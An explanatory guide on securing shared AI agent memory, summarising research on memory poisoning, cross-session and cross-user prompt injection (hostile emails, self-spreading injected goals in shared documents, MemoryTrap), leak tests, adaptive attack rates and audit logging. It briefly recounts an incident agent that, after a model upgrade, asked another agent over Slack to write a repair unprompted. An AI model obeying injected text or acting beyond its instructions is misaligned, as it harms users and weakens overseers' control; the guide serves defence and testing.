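The harness can quarantine a doubtful note, keeping it out of ordinary searches until someone reviews it. Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense* lists quarantine, along with allowing, redacting and blocking, among the options of Agent Memory Guard, a reference tool from the security organisation OWASP. The comparison includes a rival product, so a company should check the list against OWASP's documentation.

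Quarantine suits notes that would change something important. If a session reads an email with a new billing address and tries to save it, the harness can hold the note and keep the old address in use until Ana confirms the new one through a contact she already has. Quarantined notes need a time limit, or the queue will fill with notes nobody has read. When a note reaches the limit, the harness should delete it instead of releasing it.

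Some bad notes will still get through, so the company also needs a way to undo them. Agent Memory Guard can take snapshots of the memory and restore an earlier one. It also records cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change when the data does. A hash can reveal direct edits to the store, but it doesn't help with the false address, because the assistant saved that through the normal route.

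Restoring a snapshot is quick, but it also deletes good notes. Suppose Ana's sessions save 12 notes a day, the false address enters memory on Monday, and she discovers it on Thursday evening. Restoring Sunday's snapshot removes 48 notes, although perhaps only three came from the hostile email. If the harness recorded each note's sources, it can remove those three and keep the other 45. Narrow summaries help here too, as they did in the LinEra test.

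*MemSecBench* (2026) treats a memory repair as a security failure if it leaves the false information in place or removes good memories along with the bad one. The company should therefore test a repair by rerunning the task that caused the harm, then running a few harmless tasks that depend on nearby notes.

A repair for Ana would go in this order:

1. Stop her sessions and cancel their tokens, so that no session saves the address again from its context.
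2. Move the hostile email out of the inbox. If it stays there, the next session that reads her mail may recreate the note.
3. Remove the note and everything derived from it, including copies in drafts, the team folder, the customer's record and caches.
4. Cancel any approval based on it. In PerMIT, an accepted value becomes a separate trusted copy, so deleting the original leaves the approved address in use.
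5. Search the logs for actions that used the address, and contact the people affected.

Step 5 can take longer than the rest, because restoring the memory doesn't recall an invoice that has already gone to the wrong address.

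## Letting agents and users share context

Giving each assistant a separate memory limits the damage from a bad note, but it also prevents assistants from sharing facts that a whole team needs. For example, once Ana has confirmed customer 17's new billing address by phone, every assistant that invoices the customer needs it. If each assistant has to learn the address separately, Ana's colleagues will keep using the old one or repeat her call.

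*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in current frameworks for groups of agents, either all the agents share one memory, which leaks private information, or each has its own and learns nothing from the others. Sharing does have benefits. The *AIM* paper cites a 2024 study by Gao and Zhang in which a shared memory pool improved agents' answers to questions, and shared notes helped some of the new agents in the PerMIT experiments.

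### Counting the sessions one item can reach

A simple way to compare the options is by reach, the number of sessions that can load a given item. At Ana's company, reach depends on who shares the store. The last column below gives the expected number of exposures, writers × 0.001 × reach, if each of the 200 sessions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a bad item.

| Who shares the store | Sessions that can write | Reach of one bad item | Expected exposures |
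|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one store per session) | 200, each to its own | 1 | 0.2 |
| One employee's sessions | 200, each to its user's store | 5 | 1 |
| One team | 200, each to its team's store | 40 | 8 |
| The whole company, everyone writes | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| The whole company, two employees write | 10 | 200 | 2 |

A company-wide store with two writers exposes fewer sessions than team stores that everyone can write to. The company should therefore restrict write access first for facts that everyone needs. But each mistake that gets past the two writers still reaches all 200 sessions, and an attacker knows whom to target.

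Reach is a lower bound on how far a bad item can spread, because a session that loads the item can copy it into another store. Reach also measures exposure to false or hostile content better than it measures disclosure, since a secret may do harm if even one wrong person reads it. For example, Ben can read a note about customer 17 in the team folder, although the database would refuse him that customer's record.

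### Five ways to share

| Way to share | What the other session gets | Reach of a bad item | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | Any note that matches its search | Up to 200 | One bad write can affect everyone |
| Private and shared tiers | Its own user's notes and the team's | 5 or 40 | Someone has to choose a tier for each note |
| Curated artefact | A document or workspace prepared for reuse | Every session that loads it | A mistake looks like an approved instruction |
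| Typed message | A few fields in fixed formats | 1 | It can't express anything the format lacks |
| One-time grant | One item, for one session | 1 | The session may save what it has read |

A common pool is most dangerous when several agents share a single model call. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested this with two simulated robots whose actions came from one call. Hostile text in one robot's observations also changed the other robot's actions, in three of five runs in one test and all five in another. Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread, even though the robots still shared a planner and a memory. Each robot remained vulnerable to text in its own observations, and five runs per test is a very small sample. Still, saving money is little reason to combine Ana's and Ben's requests in one call.

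With two tiers, the hard decision is which private notes to promote. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates this decision from access control. Access rules determine who may read a note, but not whether it should have a lasting effect on how a whole group of agents behaves. For example, Ana's preference for short emails can stay private even if nobody would object to sharing it.

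Typed messages limit what can pass between two agents. Suppose Ben's assistant asks Ana's about the dispute, and the reply has three fields: a status from a list of four, one of the 480 customer numbers, and a date in the next 30 days. That allows 4 × 480 × 30 = 57,600 possible replies, or just under 16 bits of information. The format cannot carry a hostile instruction or the complete medical record that one agent passed to another in the AgentLeak tests. A field can still contain a false value. A hijacked assistant could also leak a ten-digit account number, which takes about 33 bits, by encoding it across three messages, so the harness should limit how many messages it accepts.

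A one-time grant suits exceptions. If Ben covers for Ana on Friday, the authorisation server can let one of his sessions read one note that day. But if the session saves a summary, the summary can remain available after the grant expires. The harness therefore has to prevent the session from saving anything after it opens the note, or give the summary the same readers and expiry date as the original.

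### Permissions that change over time

Lists of who can read a memory go out of date when people change teams or contracts end. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by storing permissions separately from the memories, in graphs that link users, agents and resources and can change over time.

Their system stores memories as fragments. A private fragment is visible only to the user it came from, while a shared one may be visible to others. Each fragment carries a permanent record of which agents contributed to it, which resources they used and when. The system can therefore check an old fragment against today's permissions. Ana's company could write the check for fragment *m*, user *u* and agent *a* at time *t* as

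agents(m) ⊆ A_t(u) and resources(m) ⊆ R_t(a)

where A_t(u) is the set of agents the user may currently use, and R_t(a) is the set of resources the agent may currently reach on that user's behalf.

Suppose Ana's session saves a fragment about the delivery charge, based on customer 17's record and the courier's tracking service. While Ben covers for Ana, he is allowed to use both sources, so his session can read the fragment. When he stops covering for her, an administrator removes the link between his sessions and the record. The fragment then no longer appears in his searches, and nobody has to find or edit it.

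Rezazadeh and colleagues use two kinds of policy around this check. A write policy determines whether the system keeps a fragment and whether it shares that fragment. A read policy can present a filtered or altered version, so that Ben might learn how customer 17 pays but not how much. If a language model makes the altered version, it can reveal the amount by mistake.

The design is better at preventing disclosure than hostile influence. If an assistant saves a false claim from a public web page as a fragment, the permission check lets every user read it because every user is allowed to read the source. The provenance record would help the company find the fragment later. A fragment with many sources is hard to share, because only someone with access to all of them can read it.

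There is also less evidence for the enforcement than for the idea. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* points out that papers on Collaborative Memory and similar designs report no measurements of enforcement on a live service.

### Testing a live shared memory

That paper tests MemClaw, a commercial memory service whose developers wrote most of the paper. MemClaw can limit a memory to one agent, a team of agents or a whole customer account, or attach a more specific policy. The earlier leaks through memory IDs involved a key with read access to the whole account, so the testers tried again with keys for individual agents. An agent without permission to read other teams' memories could still fetch one of them. The gateway had correctly identified the agent, but the code that fetched the memory checked only the customer account.

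The developers fixed the fault the next day, and all 36 forbidden attempts in a repeat test failed. A design review would not have caught the fault, because the scopes looked right.

In the sharing test, agents in the writer's team found a new fact in 117 of 120 attempts, and agents in other teams found it in none of 80. But in the test described earlier, the same search leaked in 72 of 164 forbidden attempts. Only 20 of those 164 attempts came from inside the writer's team, so at least 52 of the leaks crossed team boundaries. The paper does not explain this difference, so the lack of leaks in the sharing test is weak evidence that the search keeps teams apart.

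Shared memory also needs a way to handle contradictions between people. When two conflicting facts both entered the store, MemClaw marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But a filter for near-duplicates often rejected one of the facts first. The filter blocked 206 of 400 writes, and MemClaw resolved only 98 of 200 conflicts overall. Some of the rejected writes were true duplicates, because the test reused similar wording.

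The order of the two checks matters for customer 17. A note with the false billing address and a note with the right one differ by a few characters, so a duplicate filter that runs first could reject the correction and leave the whole team using the false address. The paper recommends checking for contradictions before duplicates, at least when the software can identify the customer and the field that the note describes.

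Provenance tracking was MemClaw's strongest result. The testers built 50 chains of four memories, each derived from the one before, and traced every chain back to its first memory, with the correct writer identified at each step. The test covered one customer account and did not compare MemClaw with a rival system. The developers published the unflattering results along with the good ones and released their test records, which makes the study more useful than most vendors' tests of their own products.

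### Sharing a workspace instead of a transcript

If Ana has spent an hour teaching her assistant to prepare the monthly invoice review, the easiest way to share those instructions with colleagues is to give them the whole conversation. But that also gives them her private remarks, failed attempts and any hostile text the assistant read.

Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026), in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, describe a system in use at Apple that saves a workspace instead. It keeps four kinds of information:

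- the task's rules and preferences, such as which colour marks a late payment;
- a summary of the data's structure;
- the settings for tools and data sources;
- the format the result must follow.

It also keeps the finished product and its earlier versions, but discards the model's reasoning, the tool logs and the failed attempts. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can use it with their own data but not change the original.

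Pedada and colleagues tested the approach on four public datasets. In the first session, an agent built a dashboard with a specified background colour. In the next session, the agent had to rebuild the dashboard from updated data without being told the colour again.

| What the next session received | Dashboards completed correctly | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 12 | 3,800 |
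| The full transcript | 8 of 12 | 7,700 |
| The workspace | 12 of 12 | 3,900 |

The workspace and the transcript both did reliably better than sharing nothing, but 12 trials are too few to show that the workspace is better than the transcript. The workspace also included the earlier dashboard as a separate file to revise, so the curated instructions may not explain all of its benefit. Pedada and colleagues didn't compare the workspace with a page of handwritten instructions, the obvious alternative for Ana. In 24 tasks from the company's own work, the differences in completion were too small to be reliable.

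None of these experiments tested security. Leaving out the transcript should reduce both leaks and contamination, but two of the saved categories need care. The data summary includes sample rows and lists of values, so a workspace that appears to describe only a table's columns could contain customers' names. The task's rules go into the instructions that every later session receives, so if hostile text gets into them, each colleague's assistant will load it as an instruction. A person should therefore read the summary and the rules before publishing a workspace, and only a few people should be stewards.

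The system's best isolation feature is that it separates a program from its data. The agent writes code that loads data when it runs, so a colleague can use the same code on another source with the same columns. Ben could run Ana's invoice review on his own two customers without receiving anything about hers.

### When the model guards a shared pool

A company could put everyone's notes in one pool and tell the model who is allowed to know what. *GATEMEM* (2026) tests how well this works. The benchmark has 91 simulated episodes set in hospitals, offices, universities and households. An episode averages 223 messages among 13 people, who add facts, change permissions and ask the assistant to forget things. At 2,218 checkpoints, someone asks a question, and a model grades the answer. On a sample that people also graded, the model's grades matched theirs at least 97.7% of the time.

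The score combines three rates:

score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

U is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers completely. A is the share of forbidden questions on which it violates the access rules, and F is the share of questions about deleted information on which it fails to forget. These are the results with GPT-5.4 for three of the systems tested:

| Domain | What the model receives | U | A | F | Score |
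|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Full history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | **80.1** |
| Medical | Search results | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% | 44.7 |
| Medical | Search results after a policy filter | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8 |
| Office | Full history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5 |
| Office | Search results | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0 |
| Office | Search results after a policy filter | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | **57.0** |

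Full history wins easily in the medical domain but loses narrowly in the office. The middle rows help explain why. In the medical domain, switching from full history to a search lowered utility by 27 points, and adding the policy filter lowered it by another 28. Many medical questions come from people with partial rights, such as relatives who may know the time of an appointment but not its purpose, and the filtered system often refused legitimate requests. In the office, the filter didn't lower utility, and it reduced violations by a third compared with the plain search. Full history still answered more questions there, but it leaked too much to come out ahead.

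In the office, the filter and full history effectively tied. The half-point difference between them corresponds to one legitimate question out of 154, and each did better with three of the six models tested.

The combined score doesn't show how often an assistant leaks, which is what matters to Ana's company. An assistant that forgets perfectly scores 60 if it answers 90% of legitimate questions and leaks on a third of forbidden ones, but also if it answers 60% and leaks nothing. GPT-5.4 with the full office history gave away protected information or otherwise broke the access rules about one time in three, which would be unacceptable for customer records whatever its score. Using the full history also becomes impractical as a store grows. The benchmark's history held at most 300 messages, while the pool imagined earlier had 100,000 notes.

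These results provide little evidence about hard partitions, because almost all the systems relied on the model to enforce the access rules. Each system's prompt included the requester's identity and the rules. Only the policy-aware search removed records before the model ran, and *GATEMEM* describes even this as a lightweight method without a dedicated mechanism for governance. The search's violations in 10.9% and 19.9% of cases may have occurred because the filter let forbidden records through, or because the model worked out the answer from permitted ones.

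A partition would also need permissions that software can look up. In the benchmark, people grant and withdraw access in ordinary conversation, such as when a manager mentions that someone else is taking over a project. Either a model has to interpret the remark, or someone has to update the access list. Ana's company should require the update. Otherwise, a session could get a customer's record by reading an email whose sender claims that the session's user is now responsible for the account.

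### Permitted facts that add up to a secret

Suppose Ana writes in the team folder that the average discount on three accounts is 12%. Ben manages two of them and knows that their discounts are 8% and 10%. The third account is customer 17, so he can calculate its discount:

3 × 12% − 8% − 10% = 18%

Ben has read only facts he was allowed to read. If the harness had calculated the average, information-flow labels would have hidden it from him, because one of the inputs was a rate he may not see. But Ana typed the average herself, so the harness has no record of the inputs. A less precise figure, such as "under 15%", would have let Ben conclude only that customer 17's discount was below 27%.

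An assistant can also reveal a fact by confirming someone's guess. In one *GATEMEM* case, a relative asked which of two clinics a patient's chart came from. Two of the systems chose a restricted answer, which should have protected the patient, but still named a clinic. The wording of a refusal can reveal a fact too, if the assistant says "I can't discuss the merger" when a merger exists and "I have no information" when none does.

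The harness could record what each person has received and withhold any fact that would complete a secret. This works only for combinations of facts that someone listed in advance, and the record doesn't include what people learn elsewhere, such as in a meeting. A fact that would be damaging when combined with common knowledge is therefore safer outside the shared store, even if it looks harmless alone.

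### Copies that survive deletion

*Who Remembers What?* recommends that a shared memory system get a user's consent before sharing information learned from them, and let them inspect and delete that information. Deletion becomes harder as more agents read the information, because each may save its own version. If Ana shares a note and each of her seven teammates' assistants saves a summary, deleting the note leaves the seven summaries in place.

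The company can use provenance records to find those copies. In the MemClaw test, each memory stored a link to its parent, which let the testers trace a conclusion back to its source. To delete a note and everything derived from it, the company has to follow the links in the other direction, from the parent to all its children. Without an index of those links, it will have to search the entire store. The records don't cover copies in emails or printed reports, which have no links.

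Some shared items draw on several people's sessions. Suppose five employees' sessions contributed to a guide on handling delivery disputes, and one employee withdraws her notes. Keeping the guide would ignore her request, but deleting it would destroy the other four employees' work. The cleanest solution is to hide the guide and have a model write it again from the remaining sources, which the company must therefore keep.

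*GATEMEM* tests whether the assistant reveals deleted information, but not whether copies remain in databases, search indexes or caches. Some models often failed even this easier test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and smaller model, failed on 64.9% of the office questions when its prompt contained the full history. The prompt then included both the deleted text and the request to forget it, so the model had to act as if the text were gone. Asking the assistant to confirm a guess was among the most effective ways to recover deleted information.

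### Spread without an attacker

A well-meant instruction from one user can cause harm when an agent applies it to another user's work. Suppose customer 17 is exempt from sales tax, so Ana tells her assistant to leave tax off the invoices. If the harness saves this to the team's memory as "leave tax off invoices", Ben's assistant may undercharge his customers for tax. Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination.

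Neither taint labels nor filters would catch this, just as they would not catch the user's instruction to skip confirmation during a clean-up. The harness should save the customer's number with the instruction and load the instruction only for that customer's invoices. When a session proposes a shared rule without such a limit, the harness can prompt Ana to say whether it applies to all customers before saving it.

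### Spread through ordinary documents

Giving each assistant a private memory doesn't stop an attack from spreading if people keep exchanging files. *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* (2026) studies assistants that have no shared memory and can't contact each other. Users ask them to read and write documents, then pass those documents on to colleagues. In the attack, an assistant reads a poisoned document and saves a hostile goal to its memory. It later adds the goal to an unrelated document, and the next person's assistant saves the goal when it reads that document.

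The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 assistants and one poisoned document. They had tuned the attack separately for every model, using other simulations, and did not change it for the test. They also ran three larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents.

| Model | Assistants that remembered the goal | Runs in which it passed through at least four assistants in a row | Assistants affected in the larger simulations |
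|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

A bad note in Ana's private memory has a reach of five sessions. These results suggest it could spread much further if her assistant also writes documents for colleagues. Resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end the spread, because the next affected document can restart it. In one of the larger simulations, a single document directly or indirectly caused 22 of the 30 infections.

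In the main experiments on the attack, the assistants had to send their documents to an outside service run by the attacker, which restored the hostile text whenever an assistant had garbled it. The list of permitted destinations on Ana's runtimes would block that service. The hostile text could still spread without it, but it would degrade with each copy because assistants summarise and paraphrase.

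The researchers needed 4,002 trial runs to find a version of the attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped after 571 for Grok 4.6 because of the expense, so the study doesn't show whether that model would resist a longer search. The study also cites an OpenAI report that similar self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, with no observed effect outside simulated tools.

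Besides the network, memory writes and shared documents are good places for the company to intervene. One classifier checked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every affected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones, and an attacker who knew about it might evade it. Among affected assistants, the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions, and their documents tended to have many readers. Ana's company should therefore screen a template that all 40 employees open before it screens a memo for one colleague.

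The harness can also store the taint label with each document, as it does with a note. The label disappears if an employee pastes the text into a new file, so the harness should treat documents without a known origin as outside text.

### Deciding what to share

For each fact that somebody wants to share, the company can work through these steps:

1. **Find out who needs it.** Name the tasks that fail without the fact and the sessions that do them. If there are none, keep it private.
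2. **Check every source.** The new readers should have access to everything the fact came from, or a responsible person should approve a version that leaves out the rest. If the fact came from an employee's private notes, ask that employee.
3. **Consider what readers already know.** If the fact would reveal a secret in combination with other information, make it less precise or keep it out.
4. **Choose the narrowest form that works.** Try a typed field first, then a curated document, and use free-text notes only when neither can express the fact. Use a one-time grant for exceptions. Don't share transcripts.
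5. **Limit the writers.** As reach increases, fewer people should be able to write. One named person should confirm any value that can trigger a payment, an email to a new recipient or a change to a record.
6. **Save its limits with it.** The harness should record the owner, the sources, the taint label and the customer or task that the fact applies to.
7. **Set an end.** Tie the fact to an event, such as the end of the dispute, or to a review date. Check the reader's current permissions at every use until then.
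8. **Plan its removal.** Before sharing the fact, make sure that the company can find the copies and replace the original with a correction.

Applied to Ana's work, the steps might give these results:

| Fact | Who gets it | Form | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 17's confirmed billing address | Sessions that may read the customer's record | A field in the record, which only Ana can change | Until a confirmed replacement |
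| Customer 17's discount limit | Whoever covers for Ana | One-time grant, with no saving | One day |
| Progress of the dispute | Assistants of colleagues who deal with the customer | Typed message with a status and a date | The receiving session |
| How to prepare the monthly review | The team | Workspace without customer data, with two stewards | Until the next quarterly review |
| Ana's hospital appointment | The team | "Unavailable" in the calendar | Until the appointment is over |

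The procedure is slowest when an urgent fact comes from outside and everyone needs it. If a courier emails Ana that a strike will stop deliveries tomorrow, all 200 sessions may need to warn customers, but a hostile email could make the same claim. Ana can call the courier to check, then publish a typed notice with a region, a date and an expiry time. Until she does, the other assistants will keep promising deliveries that may not arrive.

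## Testing the isolation and running it day to day

A control can look right in a design review and still fail in use, as MemClaw's check on fetched memories did. So Ana's company needs a test it can run before launch and after every change.

### An acceptance test in six steps

The company should run the test on a copy of the live system filled with invented customers, using test accounts that have Ana's and Ben's rights. Each step also needs a control, an action that should succeed, because otherwise a broken search would look like perfect isolation.

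| Step | What must still work | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plant a unique, harmless marker in one of Ana's sessions and search for it from others | Ana's later sessions for the same purpose find it | It appears only where the inventory of channels allows |
| 2. Reuse an expired token | The same token worked before it expired | The gateway refuses it, returns no data and logs the attempt |
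| 3. Request Ana's memory from Ben's session | Ana's session gets the memory | Ben's session gets nothing by any route, and the error is the same as for a memory that doesn't exist |
| 4. Contact a network address that isn't on the list | A listed address answers | The company's own test server outside receives nothing |
| 5. Delete an item and probe for copies | Neighbouring notes are still there | No session can load the item, and no copy remains except in backups with a known expiry date |
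| 6. Revoke a live session and time the cut-off | Ana's login and her other sessions continue | Sending and changes stop within five seconds, and reads stop by the time the token expires, for sub-agents too |

The marker should be a random string inside a harmless sentence about something unusual, such as a customer's prize herons. The string identifies a copy beyond doubt, and the herons give a semantic search something to match. A summary may drop the string and keep the herons, so testers should look for both. Using a different string for each channel also shows which one leaked. Testers should search the whole context that the harness assembles, including the contexts of sub-agents, because a model can receive the marker without mentioning it in a reply. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* describes MemoryTrap, a since-repaired attack on Claude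 Code in which one poisoned memory could spread across sessions, users and sub-agents.

In step 2, the testers should send the expired token straight to the gateway, because the credential broker may fetch a new token and make the expired one appear to work. In step 3, they should try a search, a fetch by the memory's ID, a question Ana has just asked (in case a cache holds her answer) and a request with no user ID.

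For step 4, code inside the runtime should try to reach the test server by domain name, by IP address and through a redirect from a permitted site. DNS lookups can carry data out, so the server should record them too. The testers should also try uploading data to the model's provider with a second account's key, which is how files got out of Claude Cowork.

In step 5, the testers should also ask the assistant to confirm a guess about the deleted item, as in *GATEMEM*. They should then restore a backup. If the deleted item returns, the company needs a list of deletions to reapply after every restore.

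In the last step, a test session reads a record and sends a test email every second. The cut-off time is the time between the revocation order and the last successful action. The testers should give the order just after a token renewal, when the token has the most time left before it expires, and report the slowest of several runs. The five-second limit is only an example, but the company has to set its own limit before it sees the results.

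Ordinary code determines most of these outcomes, so testers learn more from trying additional routes than from repeating an identical request. A single failure is enough to reject the system.

### What a clean result can show

Tests in which a hostile email tries to mislead the model need many trials, because the same email can fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose the testers run 60 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 5%, a clean result would still occur with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. After *n* clean trials, the highest true rate that the testers have to allow for at 95% confidence is

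p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The last column below gives the chance that an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once.

| Clean trials | Highest true rate to allow for | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

Three hundred clean trials can't rule out an attack that would probably succeed at least once if someone sent 100 emails. If an attack succeeds and the developers fix the flaw, they should restart the count at zero with new emails, since the fix may stop only the old ones.

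These figures are too optimistic when the trials resemble each other. Some of the perfect scores on Trojan Hippo Bench come from 60 runs that tried five emails 12 times each. If every run of the same email ended the same way, the test would contain only five independent results, and the highest rate to allow for would be 45%. The right limit is probably between that and the figure for 60 independent runs, but a test with no successes can't show where.

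The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the tests, whereas real attackers adapt their attacks based on what fails and what nearly works. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, but 5–6% of the time within 100 adaptive attempts. With 100 independent attempts at exactly 0.1% each, the chance of at least one success would be 9.5%. The measured rate was lower, perhaps because some scenarios resisted every attempt. Reporting only the first-attempt rate would still make the danger look about 50 times smaller.

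A system that appears safe can also prove vulnerable when attackers adapt. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna in *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* took thousands of trial runs to find, so a tester who stopped after 300 might have reported that the model was safe. The company should spend some of its testing budget on people or programs that revise their attacks, and state how many attempts they made.

The same report should give utility separately for each kind of task. Suppose the testers run 300 harmless tasks, of which 20 are replies to customers, and a new rule blocks all 20. The assistant still completes 93% of tasks overall, but Ana can no longer use it for her main job. Even good results from a small group of tasks need caution, because 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

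### Logs that link a memory to an action

Once the system is live, the company depends on its logs to reconstruct what happened. An ordinary log is a poor guide to a hijacked session. Anthropic points out that after a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. To make that call intelligible, the log has to include what the session had read beforehand. For the false billing address, a useful entry might look like this:

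| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User, taken from the login token | Ana |
| Session and purpose | 83, customer 17's billing |
| Memory items in the context | Note 412, tainted, saved from Monday's email |
| Action | Email the invoice to the new address |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 14 of the rules, after Ana confirmed the address |
| Result | Sent at 10:04 |

When Ana discovers the mistake, the security team can look up where note 412 came from, then find every session that loaded it and every action that followed. Schneider warns in *Memory poisoning in AI agents* that if an agent has stored weeks of email summaries without their sources, it may be impossible to find the email that caused the trouble. *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*, from the identity-security industry body IDSA, describes a similar chain from the original prompt through the policy decision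 to the action.

Commercial products supply part of this. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that Claude Cowork can stream each tool call to a company's monitoring system, along with its parameters, result, duration, user and session. He doesn't list the memories in the context among these fields, so Ana's harness would have to record them. He acknowledged in July that Cowork's activity was missing from Anthropic's formal audit logs.

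A log this detailed becomes a second store of sensitive data. Cowork's stream includes the text of prompts by default, while in Claude Code an administrator has to turn that on. The security team could end up reading about Ana's hospital appointment, even though the memory rules hide it from most of her own sessions. The routine log should therefore hold ID numbers for notes and messages, with the text in a separate store where fewer people can read it and it is deleted sooner.

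Replacing a value with its hash may not protect it. A computer can hash every possible ten-digit account number and look for the match, so the company needs a hash that also depends on a secret key.

AWS recommends a tamper-evident history of changes to an agent's memory, but step 5 of the acceptance test requires deleted text to disappear. The company can meet both requirements by encrypting each logged text with a separate key. Destroying that key makes the text unreadable and leaves the sequence of entries intact.

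When agents read logs or incident reports, any attack prompts recorded there re-enter a model's context. After Anthropic's February test with the stolen cloud credentials, staff posted the working prompt in an internal chat channel, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that channel. Staff then added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

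### Alerts, false alarms and shutdown

Most alerts will be false, because harmful actions are rare. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether a command needs a person's attention, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful at Ana's company, where 200 sessions take 2,000 consequential actions a day. A classifier with the same error rates would raise about eight false alarms a day and catch a harmful action about once every six days. About 98% of its alarms would be false, and if each one shut down a session, about eight sessions would be stopped needlessly every day.

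The response should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. The company can keep permanent markers in private memories. If Ana's marker turns up in Ben's context, an innocent explanation is unlikely, and the harness can revoke the session at once. A session that only behaves unusually could lose the right to send email and save notes until someone has reviewed it. Either response is better than an alert that leaves the session's access unchanged. Microsoft describes a gap in which an agent is already marked as compromised in the logs but can still access the resource, and recommends a policy that automatically blocks high-risk agent identities.

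For larger incidents, Clinton recommends planning three levels of shutdown. Cowork's administrators can disable write operations in one connector, withdraw access from one group of users, or turn off connectors for everyone, including in active sessions. Step 6 should include timing each one, because a shutdown that blocks only new sessions would leave the hijacked session running.

Officials disagree about how closely people should supervise agents. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on US government technology, reports that an adviser at Customs and Border Protection wants a person always in the loop. A security lead at the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies have enough staff for this, and preferred narrow rights and continuous monitoring. At an event in December, according to MeriTalk, the technology chief of the vendor Appgate said that manual intervention may be too slow to prevent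 data theft. Appgate has a commercial interest in this view because it is developing an automatic kill switch, but he also acknowledged that critical systems may need a person to stop false alarms from shutting them down.

Dwell time and coverage can show whether the arrangement works. Anthropic's guide to zero trust for agents recommends tracking both, according to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026). Dwell time is the delay between an anomaly and a person noticing it, and coverage is the share of alerts that someone investigates. If the security team investigates only four of the company's eight daily alerts, its coverage is 50%, however good the classifier is.

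The company also has to repeat the acceptance test when it changes the model, even if it changes nothing else. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff handle outages. In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and kept the same tools, permissions and prompts. The agent found the cause of a fault before the responsible person arrived, and asked another agent over Slack to write a repair without being told to. A person reviewed the repair before it went live, so no harm followed, but nobody had planned for the two agents to work together. An inventory of channels made for the older model would probably have omitted the Slack channel between them.

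### Anthropic's guide as a checklist

Anthropic's guide, published in May 2026, sorts controls into three tiers. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), the announcement, calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. The guide's own names, as Pomerium quotes and describes them, are Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. "Advanced" is therefore the middle tier in one version and the top tier in the other, so a supplier who claims to meet it should list the actual controls. Using the guide's names, Pomerium gives these among others:

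| Control | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic IDs, short-lived tokens | Certificates that both ends of a connection check | Keys held in hardware, with attestation |
| Access | Fixed roles, deny by default | Rules that consider context, temporary extra rights | A new decision at every action |
| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware that protects programs while they run |
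| Records | Logs with request IDs | Unalterable logs, traces across agents | Full provenance |

Ana's company would fall into different tiers for different controls. Its separate decision on each tool call belongs to the top tier, but its microVMs are closer to the middle one. The company should choose each control based on how much damage a failure could do, rather than aim for the same tier throughout.

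Pomerium's table has no row for memory. According to Black & White Path's *Anthropic's "Zero Trust for AI Agents" Ebook*, the guide covers memory in the seventh of its eight implementation stages, which includes session isolation, context integrity checks and retention rules. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of OWASP guidance, also recommends isolation, expiry dates and integrity checks. Even with these sensible measures, the false billing address would stay in memory until it expired, so the company still needs taint labels and confirmation of exact values.

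The guide's best-known idea is to ask whether each control makes an attack impossible or just tedious, because an automated attacker can keep trying indefinitely and each attempt costs almost nothing. Expiring tokens, cryptographic identities and the absence of a network path pass this test, while rate limits, unusual port numbers and text-message codes fail. Sprinto's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents* reports that controls that only make attacks tedious don't qualify even for the lowest tier.

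Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, argues that the short-lived bearer tokens in the guide's baseline fail the guide's own test, because they make theft less useful but not impossible. He prefers requests signed with a private key that never leaves the agent. Hardt promotes a rival protocol built on this idea, but he is right about the tokens, and DPoP offers similar protection within OAuth.

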